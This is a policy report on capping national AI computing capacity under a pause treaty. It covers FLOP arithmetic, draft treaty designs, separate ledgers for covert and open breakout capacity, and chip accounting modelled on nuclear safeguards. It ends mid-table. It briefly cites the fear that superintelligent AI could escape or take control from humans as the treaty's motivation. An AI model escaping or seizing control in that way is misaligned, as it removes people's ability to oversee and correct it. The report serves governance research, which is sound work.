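# Capping each state's computing capacity in an AI pause treaty: estimating what could be used in secret and what could be used in an open breakout

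## What a compute cap in a pause treaty would limit

A pause treaty for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an agreement among states to stop, or sharply slow, the development of AI systems more capable than those already in use. No such treaty exists, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several, mostly because they fear that a system far more capable than people could escape human control. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of these proposals, they rely largely on controlling AI chips, the processors built for the repetitive arithmetic that AI models require. The capacity of this hardware, measured either in chips or in the work they do, is called compute, and a compute cap is a limit on it.

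### Why the proposals count chips

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, requires many thousands of chips to work together for a long period to adjust the model's parameters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that training compute for the most notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. The largest machines it described held more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. A state would struggle to hide a facility like that. It also could not easily substitute ordinary electronics for AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, explains that delays and memory limits make small chips far less useful in combination than their raw speed suggests. The largest successful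 decentralized training run at that point had reached about 0.1% of frontier scale.

AI chips and the machines used to make them also come from few suppliers, and they are scarce and expensive enough to leave records. A handful of companies design the chips, and a handful of factories, mainly in Taiwan, the United States and China, can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. It builds about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each, according to *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on how to enforce a pause. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described chip production as the binding constraint on how fast companies could add compute.

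A limit on dangerous capabilities would serve the purpose of a pause more directly than a limit on compute, but nobody can measure what a model can do before it is trained. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for known dangers miss unforeseen failures. It uses compute as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" because a regulator can check it in advance. It also acknowledges that the main defect of a fixed compute limit is that it goes out of date, since better training methods yield a more capable model from the same compute each year.

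### Units and the conversion between them

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures the work in a whole training run. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a data centre works. The two differ as distance differs from speed, so a slow cluster can complete a very large run if it has enough time.

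Chips come in many models, so an inspector needs a common measure to add them up. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the computing rate of one H100 chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so the draft agreement counts a run's FLOP either as 16-bit equivalents or as the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. This prevents a developer from lowering the count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

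The rated speed is a peak. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and the share of the peak that they actually deliver is called utilisation. The work that a group of chips can do is then:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

With the H100 rounded to 990 trillion FLOP/s, a utilisation of 40% and the 86,400 seconds in a day, one chip does

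990 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

The 40% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. At 30% the result is about 2.6 × 10^19, and at 50% it is about 4.3 × 10^19. The table uses 40% for clusters of three sizes, with a run of 10^24 FLOP as the target.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP per day | Time to complete 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.5 × 10^20 | about 5 years |
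| 1,000 | 3.4 × 10^22 | about 29 days |
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^24 | about 7 hours |

Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect training. Scher and colleagues judge that these matter less than operations per second. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use them for secondary checks, because they are too complicated to serve as a trigger. The resulting error is mostly in a direction that is tolerable for a treaty, because the measure overstates the danger of a warehouse of weak, poorly connected chips.

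### Two designs for a pause

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety research takes, potentially decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council in which each holds a veto. A technical body under the council would track chips and check how their owners use them. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and move any group larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, where existing AI models could continue to serve users. The draft also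 restricts research into better algorithms, because these could make up for missing hardware. If states found someone building superintelligence, they could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to disrupting the project.

The other design lets AI advance slowly and in the open. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that recommends "Plan A", which begins with a deal between the United States and China in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario who speaks only for himself, describes how the deal would work. The two governments take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones (98.5% of them, on the project's estimate) and gather them in data centres that the other side may audit. New training stops at first, then resumes under joint rules after long negotiations between the states. *A short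 summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that these rules require the leading companies to publish their algorithms and give access to their models. Both governments then raise a shared ceiling on capability in step. In the mid-2030s they hold it at around the level of the best human experts, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. Total compute keeps growing throughout. As one safeguard against the deal collapsing, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where each would destroy its machines rather than let the rival capture them.

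That growth is deliberate. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, argues that better algorithms would leak to secret projects, whereas guards can watch a building full of chips. Extra compute also lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods. The same essay acknowledges that if the deal fails, every chip added during it makes the resumed race faster, a problem it calls "dry tinder". MIRI's proposal has a smaller version of this problem, since it also leaves existing chips in working order. A critic of either plan could fairly ask how much compute a state should be allowed to own.

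### A run, a cluster or a state's total

A treaty can cap the computation used in one training run, the speed of one cluster, or the total compute a state controls. Proposals often use "compute cap" for any of these.

A run cap limits how many FLOP a run may use, as MIRI's 10^24 limit does. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft co-written by the AI policy campaigner Andrea Miotti, would similarly ban AI systems above a set amount of compute. A run cap applies directly to the act that the treaty forbids, but it requires inspectors who can tell what the chips are doing. It also needs a careful definition of "run", or a developer could stop just below the limit and continue the training as a nominally separate run. Scher and colleagues define training broadly enough to cover fine-tuning and other later adjustments, and they set a stricter limit on further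 training of finished models. A run cap alone doesn't limit how many chips a state has. A state with a million H100s could respect a 10^24 limit for years, then decide to break it and finish a run a hundred times larger in about three days.

A cluster cap limits the combined speed of chips that share a site or a network, measured in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At that size a forbidden run would take about five years, as the table shows, so inspectors don't need to monitor the owner. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a location, are joined by fast links, or work on the same task. It also limits their combined memory, to hinder training spread over many small sites. The right limit depends on its purpose. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that regulatory proposals cite 10^20 FLOP/s as a threshold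 for closer scrutiny of a cluster. That is roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed, enough to pass their other example, a run of 10^25 FLOP, in three days. A cluster cap doesn't limit the number of clusters. Thousands of small ones may be useless for a single large run today, but a state could still use them separately to test research ideas, or combine them in one building after leaving the treaty.

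A cap on the state's total closes that gap because it covers all the computing capacity held by a government, its companies and everyone else under its control, wherever the chips are. A United States export rule of January 2025, since rescinded, set a related limit by capping how much AI compute most countries could buy. CNAS discusses this precedent. An export quota is much easier to run than a treaty limit on what a country already owns or makes for itself.

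The two camps agree that the absolute amount of unmonitored compute matters, not just its share of the world's total. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring only new chips for this reason. The Plan A co-author argues that as the total grows, inspectors must account for a higher percentage of it to rule out the same amount of rogue compute. If inspectors miss 1% of the chips in a country with two million H100-equivalents, they miss 20,000. After a tenfold build-out, the same 1% is 200,000.

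Growth in compute also weakens a pause that everyone obeys. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two powers in which installed compute doubles every six months and the weaker power starts six months behind. The weaker power would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly resumed development at the outset, but only 5.7 months if it first complied for two years. These figures come from an illustrative calibration and are not forecasts, but some shortening seems hard to avoid unless something limits the hardware or the state's ability to use it for forbidden work.

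### Two accounts for each state

A single total is still a crude measure, because chips differ in how a state could misuse them. Chips in a monitored data centre are hard to use in secret, but the state could use all of them once it expelled the inspectors. It could use chips that the inspectors had never found both before and after the expulsion. A treaty authority, meaning whatever body keeps the accounts and judges compliance, could therefore keep two running ledgers for each state. The covert ledger would count the compute that the state could use for banned work without detection. The breakout ledger would count everything it could use after openly abandoning the treaty. Each ledger would have its own threshold, and a state would have to stay below both.

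This scheme combines parts of published proposals, none of which takes exactly this form. The chip tracking and the limit on unmonitored clusters come from MIRI's draft. Plan A estimates the risk of a secret project separately from the risk that the deal breaks down. *AI breakout time* comes closest to the scheme's thresholds. It proposes limits that keep every actor a chosen length of time away from dangerous AI, as the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran a year from a bomb, and the authority to tighten those limits when methods improve. Under this approach, a pause that permits a stronger model might have to allow half as many chips. However, the essay does not divide a state's compute into what it could use secretly and what it could use openly.

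### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. By 2026 the leaders of the United States and China were at least discussing AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times that year. Their May talks in Beijing produced no signed agreement on AI (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In Washington in September, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump said he would leave regulation as it was. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that the two sides reached no binding agreement but would continue the dialogue and had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents.

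The Shenzhen summit of November 19 went a little further. The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government explained how that pledge would work. None of the three meetings was reported to have produced a limit on compute, whether for a run, a cluster or a country. Chips were in the background at Shenzhen as a trade issue, because Washington had tightened its restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China just before the leaders met.

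## Covert evasion and overt breakout as two separate capacities

A state that wanted to build a forbidden AI could hide the work from inspectors, or it could expel them and work in the open. In secret, it would have plenty of time but could use only the hardware that nobody had noticed, while in the open it could use all its hardware until other states stepped in.

### What each capacity includes

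A state's covert capacity is the most compute it could use for banned work without detection, for long enough to matter. It is measured against the danger level, the amount of training or research compute judged enough to produce the AI the treaty forbids. Covert capacity therefore depends on time as well as the number of chips. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 H100-equivalents hidden for a year would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A hidden site ten times larger would do the same work in just over five weeks, so inspectors would have to find it much sooner.

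The treaty authority can only estimate covert capacity, because it consists largely of what inspectors have failed to find. The covert ledger would therefore record an upper bound, with a stated confidence, such as 95%, that the true amount is no higher.

A state's breakout capacity is the compute it could use for banned work after openly abandoning the treaty and before other states could stop it. Breakout time runs from open abandonment to the danger level. Response time is how long other states need to notice a violation, decide what to do and stop it. If breakout time is shorter than response time, the other states will be too late. (Some writers use the word differently: Gan calls a secret advance a breakout.)

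A state openly abandoning the treaty might begin lawfully, by giving notice of withdrawal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so that members can stay ahead of an outsider that has started building. A state that honoured the notice period would also give its rivals four months' warning of its departure. But a state that had decided to race might not wait, so a cautious authority would leave the notice period out of its estimates.

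### Breakout and sneak-out in nuclear arms control

Nuclear analysts, mostly in arguments about Iran, drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to AI. They call it breakout when a state rushes to build a bomb using declared uranium and centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and sneak-out when it does the same in secret plants.

Nuclear breakout time is, at its simplest, the work required divided by the rate of work. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), calculated it for Iran in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal. Turning natural uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges, each capable of up to one unit a year, so it would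 have needed 5,000/9,000 of a year, or between six and seven months. Starting from its stock of uranium already enriched to 3.5%, it would have needed only three months. Switching on another 9,000 idle centrifuges as well would have cut this to between four and six weeks.

The stock of partly enriched uranium matters so much because the early stages of enrichment take most of the effort. Reaching 20% enrichment takes about 90% of the work needed for weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). In an AI treaty, chips would correspond to the centrifuges, and models a state had already trained would correspond roughly to the partly enriched uranium.

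Heinonen judged whether a breakout time was long enough by comparing it with the total time needed to detect a violation and act on it. If Iran did not hide the work, he expected the IAEA to notice within two weeks and its board to need another week or two. If Iran hid it, laboratory tests and follow-up samples would take at least three months. Concealment can therefore delay a response even when the violation happens at a declared site.

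The 2015 Iran nuclear deal addressed breakout and covert evasion separately. Its limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks lengthened breakout time to about a year, while its monitoring was meant to expose a covert programme, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* explains. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (2014) that the negotiators worried too much about breakout. He pointed out that all six countries the IAEA had caught violating their commitments had hidden activities they should have reported, and none had openly seized declared material. He would have let Iran keep more centrifuges in return for much wider access for inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that an inspection system designed around declared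 sites repeatedly missed weapons programmes at undeclared ones, although each programme ended or came to light before it produced a bomb.

This record is good evidence that a treaty needs an estimate of covert capacity. It is weaker evidence against also estimating breakout capacity, since states may have left declared material alone because inspectors were watching it. One of Acton's six, North Korea, also later announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though according to Finke the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Open breakout would probably be a bigger part of the problem for AI than it was for Iran, because Iran had no bomb when it signed the 2015 deal, whereas the leading AI powers would enter a pause with very large stocks of working chips.

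### A breakout time for AI

The September 2026 essay on the subject defines AI breakout time as the time a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted AI to a gravely dangerous one, meaning a system that could take control from humans or help individuals cause mass deaths. It argues that the estimated breakout time should be at least two to three years. Such estimates could easily be wrong, so the margin is meant to keep the true figure above one year and give slow institutions time to react.

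The essay favors this over a fixed limit on chips or FLOP because existing models help researchers build the next ones. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous system should therefore take less time than the fifth before it. A permitted model could be harmless in itself and still leave a rogue team so close to building a dangerous system that nobody would catch it in time. A fixed hardware limit does not account for that distance. Under the essay's scheme, if a leaked method made training 20% more efficient, the authority could order states to delete the strongest permitted model and fall back on its predecessor.

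By the essay's forecast, fully autonomous self-improvement was one to two years away in September 2026, so freezing AI at that level would not have met the target of a three-year margin. The essay therefore suggests deleting the strongest models, including GPT-6. But open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, were only six to eight months behind, so deletion would extend the margin to 18 to 32 months at best. Restrictions on chips would have to provide the rest.

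Some objections to nuclear breakout time also apply to estimates based on compute. The Arms Control Association stresses that breakout time measures capacity, not intent. After the United States left the 2015 deal, Iran's breakout time fell from 12 months to between three and six, yet the State Department found in 2020 that Iran was not working on a weapon. The estimate also covers only the time needed to produce the material for a bomb, and former US officials thought that building the weapon might take another year. A figure based on compute would similarly leave out the time a state needs to collect data, fix software and repeat failed runs.

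Those omissions make the estimate too short, which is the safer error for a treaty. Not knowing the danger level is a worse problem, because it could make the estimate too short or too long. Analysts knew how well Iran's basic centrifuges worked from more than a decade of IAEA reports, but nobody has a comparable record for an AI that does not yet exist.

A fixed target can also become too lenient as hardware improves. In Gan's illustrative model, a weaker power that starts cheating after 12 months of compliance catches up with the leader in 8.6 months. Inspectors who found the project after ten months would have met a one-year standard for detection, but the cheat would already have caught up. The essay's adjustable limits could address this only if the authority recalculated them often. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, rejects the approach altogether because it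 considers AI a general-purpose technology unsuited to the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control. This raises a serious concern about the economic cost of a cap, but chips are no harder to count because AI has many uses.

Using one breakout time for both secret and open violations is also a problem, because other states would know immediately if inspectors were expelled but might not discover a secret project for a year or more. A breakout time of two years could therefore be long enough to respond to an expulsion but too short to respond to a secret project.

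### Why one total is not enough

Suppose a small state owns 30,000 H100-equivalents and has shown inspectors 5,000 of them. A large state owns two million, all in data centres where inspectors can check the work. The small state could use up to 25,000 H100-equivalents in secret. The large state could use almost none in secret, but it could expel the inspectors and perhaps reach the danger level within weeks. A cap of 100,000 on total compute would permit the small state's holdings and forbid the large state's, while a cap of two million would permit both.

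The two capacities differ in the example because monitoring limits only secret use. If monitoring did not work at all, a state could use every chip for either purpose, and a single total would be enough to describe its capacity.

The argument also holds only if states differ in the share of their chips they can hide. If every state could hide 5%, the authority could calculate each state's covert capacity from its total alone. But the share probably varies with how openly a state bought its chips, how large its sites are and how much access it gives inspectors.

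With separate accounts, states also get credit for the right concessions. Inspections reduce covert capacity, while dismantling chips reduces breakout capacity. Under a single total, a state would gain nothing by opening its data centres, and the treaty could not express a bargain like the one Acton proposed for Iran. Inspectors also need different tools for each capacity. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, finding hidden facilities is a different task from monitoring known chips, and inspectors who cannot find hidden facilities monitor only what states choose to show. Most of the technical work is about covert evasion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, notes that some of its tools could prevent overt violations but concentrates on detecting covert ones.

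A very low limit on the total number of chips a state owns would address both dangers with far less bookkeeping. If a state owned too few chips to be dangerous even when it hid them all, nobody would need to know where they were. A treaty that destroyed most AI chips could therefore reasonably rely on one tally. But MIRI's draft and Plan A both leave large numbers of chips in use, so they need a second tally.

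### Placing chips in the ledgers

The authority would enter a group of chips in the covert ledger if the state could use them for banned work now without detection, and in the breakout ledger if it could use them for banned work after renouncing the treaty but before others responded. Nearly everything in the covert ledger will also be in the breakout ledger. Compute rented abroad under a false name is an exception, since the foreign owner would probably cut it off after an open break. Chips can appear in both ledgers without being double counted, as long as no one adds the ledgers together or enters the same chips twice in one of them.

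| Item | Covert ledger | Breakout ledger | How to avoid double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips open to misuse | The share of their computing time that inspectors cannot check | All of them | If chips move to a secret site, delete the old entry |
| Hidden stock | Upper bound | Same upper bound | Do not add it to a supply estimate that already includes it |
| Chips in storage | Only those the state could remove unnoticed | All that could run in time | Keep them out of the count of active chips |
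| Closed military data centres | Upper bound | Same upper bound | Subtract them from the chips still unaccounted for |
| Small violations | Running total of unexplained losses and missed checks | Running total of losses and excess chips | Leave out any excess already in the declared count |

Banned work on declared chips is hard to classify because inspectors know where the chips are but not what they compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 verification methods, lists checks on declared chips separately from methods for finding covert projects. Both affect how much computing a state could use in secret. If inspectors could miss the misuse of 2% of the computing time on 100,000 declared chips, those chips would add the equivalent of 2,000 chips to the state's covert capacity and all 100,000 to its breakout capacity. A state could also split the work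 between declared and secret sites. Heinonen's Washington Institute fact sheet describes how Iran might enrich uranium partway in a known plant and finish it in a small hidden one. The AI equivalent would be to train a permitted model under inspection and then continue its training in secret, which would require fewer hidden chips than starting from scratch.

A hidden stock belongs in both ledgers, and inspectors may once have known about it. In June 2026 the IAEA had no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). In November it did not know exactly where an underground enrichment site at Isfahan was or whether the site held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). If inspectors similarly lost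 track of chips, the authority should keep them in the breakout ledger at the last verified count and add them to the covert ledger.

The state might also use a hidden stock in both ways, doing part of the training in secret, then renouncing the treaty and finishing quickly with all its computing capacity. The chips would still count only once in the breakout ledger, but the authority would have to allow for the work already done. If secret work could have supplied 40% of the danger level, breakout time would fall by 40%. If the authority set the breakout threshold as though every breakout started with no training done, a state could stay under both thresholds and still reach the danger level this way.

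A breakout estimate should count stored chips from the date they could be running. That might be almost at once if the state had an empty data centre with power and cooling, or at least four months later if it had to build one, based on the record construction time that Finke cites. The same issue arose with the 2015 nuclear deal, which let Iran keep roughly 15,000 surplus centrifuges, with those at its Natanz plant disconnected and in monitored storage. The Middle East Forum's *Nuclear Creepout*, by Gary Gambill, objected that the official one-year breakout time assumed Iran would leave the surplus idle for a year after expelling the inspectors. Analysts thought Iran could reconnect a significant number within a few to several months.

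Military data centres are more difficult because inspections could reveal secrets that matter in a war. An article in War on the Rocks points out that greater assurance may expose valuable information, while protecting that information leaves doubt. States have accepted some exposure before. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. A state might similarly declare where a military data centre is and how much power it receives, which would let the authority estimate the most chips it could hold. Without any check on what the chips are used for, the authority should include that maximum in both the covert and breakout estimates. The state could lower the covert estimate by accepting a check that revealed little about its software. Chips inside weapons would be harder to cover, since Harack (2025), in *Verification for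 International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in military use. Negotiators might have to settle for a fixed allowance for these chips.

Gambill's main worry was "creepout", his term for a slow series of violations, each too small to punish. The deal let Iran keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. He doubted that anyone would abandon the agreement if shipping delays regularly left another 100 kilograms within Iran's reach, and periodic peaks of up to 200 extra kilograms could shorten its breakout time by about a month. Heinonen saw something similar under the interim agreement of 2013, when Iran's stock was above its 7.5-tonne limit in every IAEA report he had seen.

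The two existing ledgers can account for creepout, because each violation changes an entry in at least one of them. Excess chips at a declared site add to the breakout ledger. Chips that a state reports as lost in transit, without proof, add to both. A cancelled inspection raises the upper bound in the covert ledger. The authority would have to keep a running total instead of closing each case when the state apologised or paid a fine. Fifty unexplained losses of 200 chips each would add up to 10,000 missing chips, which the state could put in one building.

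## How to total the computing capacity a state controls

Both ledgers depend on an estimate of how many AI chips a state has. Inspectors can count the chips a state shows them, but not the ones it hides. The treaty authority therefore also needs to work out, from factory, trade and disposal records, how many chips the state should have.

### The balance equation

For each accounting period, the authority would calculate:

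expected stock = opening stock + domestic production + lawful imports + smuggled imports − exports − failures − verified destruction

It would then subtract the chips inspectors counted. The remainder, called the residual, is the compute the state should have but inspectors have not seen.

In this invented example, the authority uses State X's opening stock, production and trade to estimate a total supply of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors have verified that the state retired 30,000 of these, which leaves an expected stock of 970,000. They count 940,000 in data centres, so the residual is 30,000.

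A state could easily abuse the entry for failures by reporting working chips as broken and keeping them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts broken and surplus chips as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, and it bars states from destroying chips without oversight. This in effect merges failures with verified destruction, so the authority doesn't subtract a chip once when it fails and again when it is shredded.

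The equation should include smuggled imports, even though nobody can measure them well. A state might install 20,000 smuggled chips in a declared data centre and hide 20,000 lawful ones elsewhere. If the authority left out smuggling, the residual would be zero despite the hidden chips. Gaming chips could also offset hidden chips if inspectors counted them but the supply estimate covered only data-centre chips, so both sides of the account have to use the same list of chip models.

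The opening stock is probably the hardest entry to establish, since states bought chips for years before a treaty gave anyone reason to record them. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. It argues that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory onwards, they need to search for hidden stock only when a state joins. But an error in the opening stock would stay in the account until someone found better evidence about the past. Nuclear analysts still have this problem with uranium. According to *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021), the uncertainty in past production of enriched uranium is about 120 tonnes either way, equivalent to about 5,000 nuclear weapons.

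### How nuclear inspectors balance their books

The safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) sets out the nuclear version of the calculation. Operators divide their plants into areas where they can measure everything that enters and leaves, and they take stock of each area at intervals. The time between two stocktakings is a material balance period. The gap between the books and the stocktaking is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

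MUF = opening inventory + increases − decreases − closing inventory

In a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, the IAEA expects some MUF even if nobody has stolen anything, because every measurement contains some error. Inspectors estimate the standard error of MUF, which is how far it would typically differ from zero if nothing were missing. They usually treat MUF of more than two or three standard errors as significant. A limit of three produces fewer false alarms than a limit of two but lets larger losses go undetected.

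The IAEA also defines a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a state to make one bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. A large plant can pass the statistical test and still be missing more than one significant quantity. The expected standard error for plutonium reprocessing is 1%, so a plant that handled 8,000 kg in a period would have an error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A state could remove small amounts and honestly record the loss as MUF, which the glossary calls "diversion into MUF". Inspectors can look for this by adding up MUF over several periods, because repeated removals accumulate while random errors tend to cancel.

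Reactors are easier to check. According to *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010), inspectors there rely mainly on item accountancy, counting fuel assemblies and rods that each contain a known amount of material. If all the material is in such items, MUF should be exactly zero, and a single missing assembly requires an explanation.

A chip authority should start each accounting period with the full expected stock, including any chips missing at the last stocktaking. Nuclear accounting instead starts each period with the amount found at the last one, so missing material drops out of the current balance and appears only in the cumulative total. If the chip authority did the same, State X could wait for the next period and start again with a residual of zero.

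### Counting chips

Chips in a data centre suit item accountancy because each is a separate object with its own serial number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors check the serial numbers and compare the site's electricity use with what its listed chips should draw. Unexplained extra use could indicate undeclared chips.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes a confidential hardware inventory report modelled on the itemised lists that nuclear plants submit. Data-centre operators would list their chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. She considers the idea sound but hard to adopt soon, because no international body has the power to demand such reports. Cost may be a smaller obstacle, since Baker roughly calculates that direct inspection costs for data centres would be similar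 to or lower than those states already accept for nuclear safeguards.

Inspectors would not have to check every chip. The IAEA chooses the size of a random sample with the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items on the list, D is the number of missing or fake items that inspectors want to be able to catch, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. Suppose State X's counted stock consisted of 940,000 H100s. To have a 95% chance of catching a state that had replaced 10,000 of them with dummies, inspectors would need to examine only 282. To catch 1,000 dummies they would need about 2,800. The formula assumes that each check is reliable and that the state cannot move chips from one site to another ahead of the inspectors. The IAEA lists such borrowing among the known ways to conceal a theft.

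Sampling can therefore make the count of declared chips very accurate at modest cost, but it cannot reveal chips that were never declared. The figure for expected stock is less reliable. Without the serial numbers of all the chips each state acquired before the treaty, the authority has to estimate supply, so the residual resembles the MUF of a plutonium plant more than that of a reactor. If manufacturers handed over complete sales records, the residual would become a list of specific missing chips.

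Ageing also makes the total harder to calculate. Some plutonium decays in storage, but physicists know the rate and can subtract the loss. Chips leave service when they break or the owner replaces them, and only the owner may know when. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales estimates puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years. Old chips remain useful for banned work. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, developers have kept using earlier generations to train frontier models for about four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which first shipped in 2022.

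The authority therefore could not drop chips from its count just because they were old. But a state that had scrapped old chips before the treaty without keeping proof would appear to be hiding them. If State X had scrapped 10,000 H100-equivalents this way, they would make up a third of its residual.

### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts chips to H100-equivalents using their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. It divides each chip model's rate by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit arithmetic instead. Epoch AI argues that the choice seldom matters, because a chip usually performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as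 16-bit ones. It would matter for a chip designed to be fast at only one of the two.

Peak arithmetic speed doesn't fully measure what a chip can do. A chip running a finished model has to keep reading the model's parameters from memory as it produces text, so memory speed often limits its output. Training makes fuller use of the chip's arithmetic because it processes many examples at once, but it also depends on the links between chips, since thousands of them have to exchange results. The two uses overlap, since developers now train models partly by having them produce large numbers of practice answers.

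Nvidia's H200, for example, is mainly an H100 with more memory (141 gigabytes instead of 80), according to Epoch AI. A stock of 100,000 H200s counts as about 100,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed, but 176,000 by memory capacity. Rated speed can also overstate a chip's practical performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute by rated speed, but cautions that this may not reflect performance in practice. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same conversion with a similar warning.

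One practical option is to keep the original inventory by chip model and treat the H100-equivalent total as a summary of it. The authority could then recalculate the total for training or for running AI models, or correct a conversion ratio that proved wrong. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) similarly recommends that AI companies log their use by chip type and publish the conversion ratios behind their totals.

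Subtracting the chips inspectors have counted from the chips a state has acquired, before converting to H100-equivalents, limits the error from a wrong conversion rate. Suppose a state has acquired 200,000 chips of a domestic model and inspectors have counted 190,000. The authority rates each chip at 0.8 of an H100, but the correct figure is 0.6. If it subtracts first, it records the 10,000 missing chips as 8,000 H100-equivalents instead of 6,000. If it converts the supply at 0.8 and the inspectors convert their count at 0.6, the apparent gap is 160,000 minus 114,000, or 46,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting first helps less with the breakout ledger, which covers all 200,000 chips and would be 40,000 H100-equivalents too high.

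### Deciding whose chips they are

A chip may be located in one country, belong to a company from another and do work for a customer in a third. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts by location and finds about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts by ownership. Neither shows who uses the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very little of that hardware. Renting affects national totals only when it crosses a border.

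A hypothetical country has 600,000 H100-equivalents in its data centres. Foreign cloud companies own 150,000 of these and use them to serve foreign customers. The country's companies own and use another 200,000 abroad, 120,000 of them in an allied state. Its developers also rent 100,000 abroad from foreign owners.

| Rule | Chips attributed to the country | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | All chips inside its borders | 600,000 |
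| Ownership | All chips that its government and companies own, anywhere | 650,000 |
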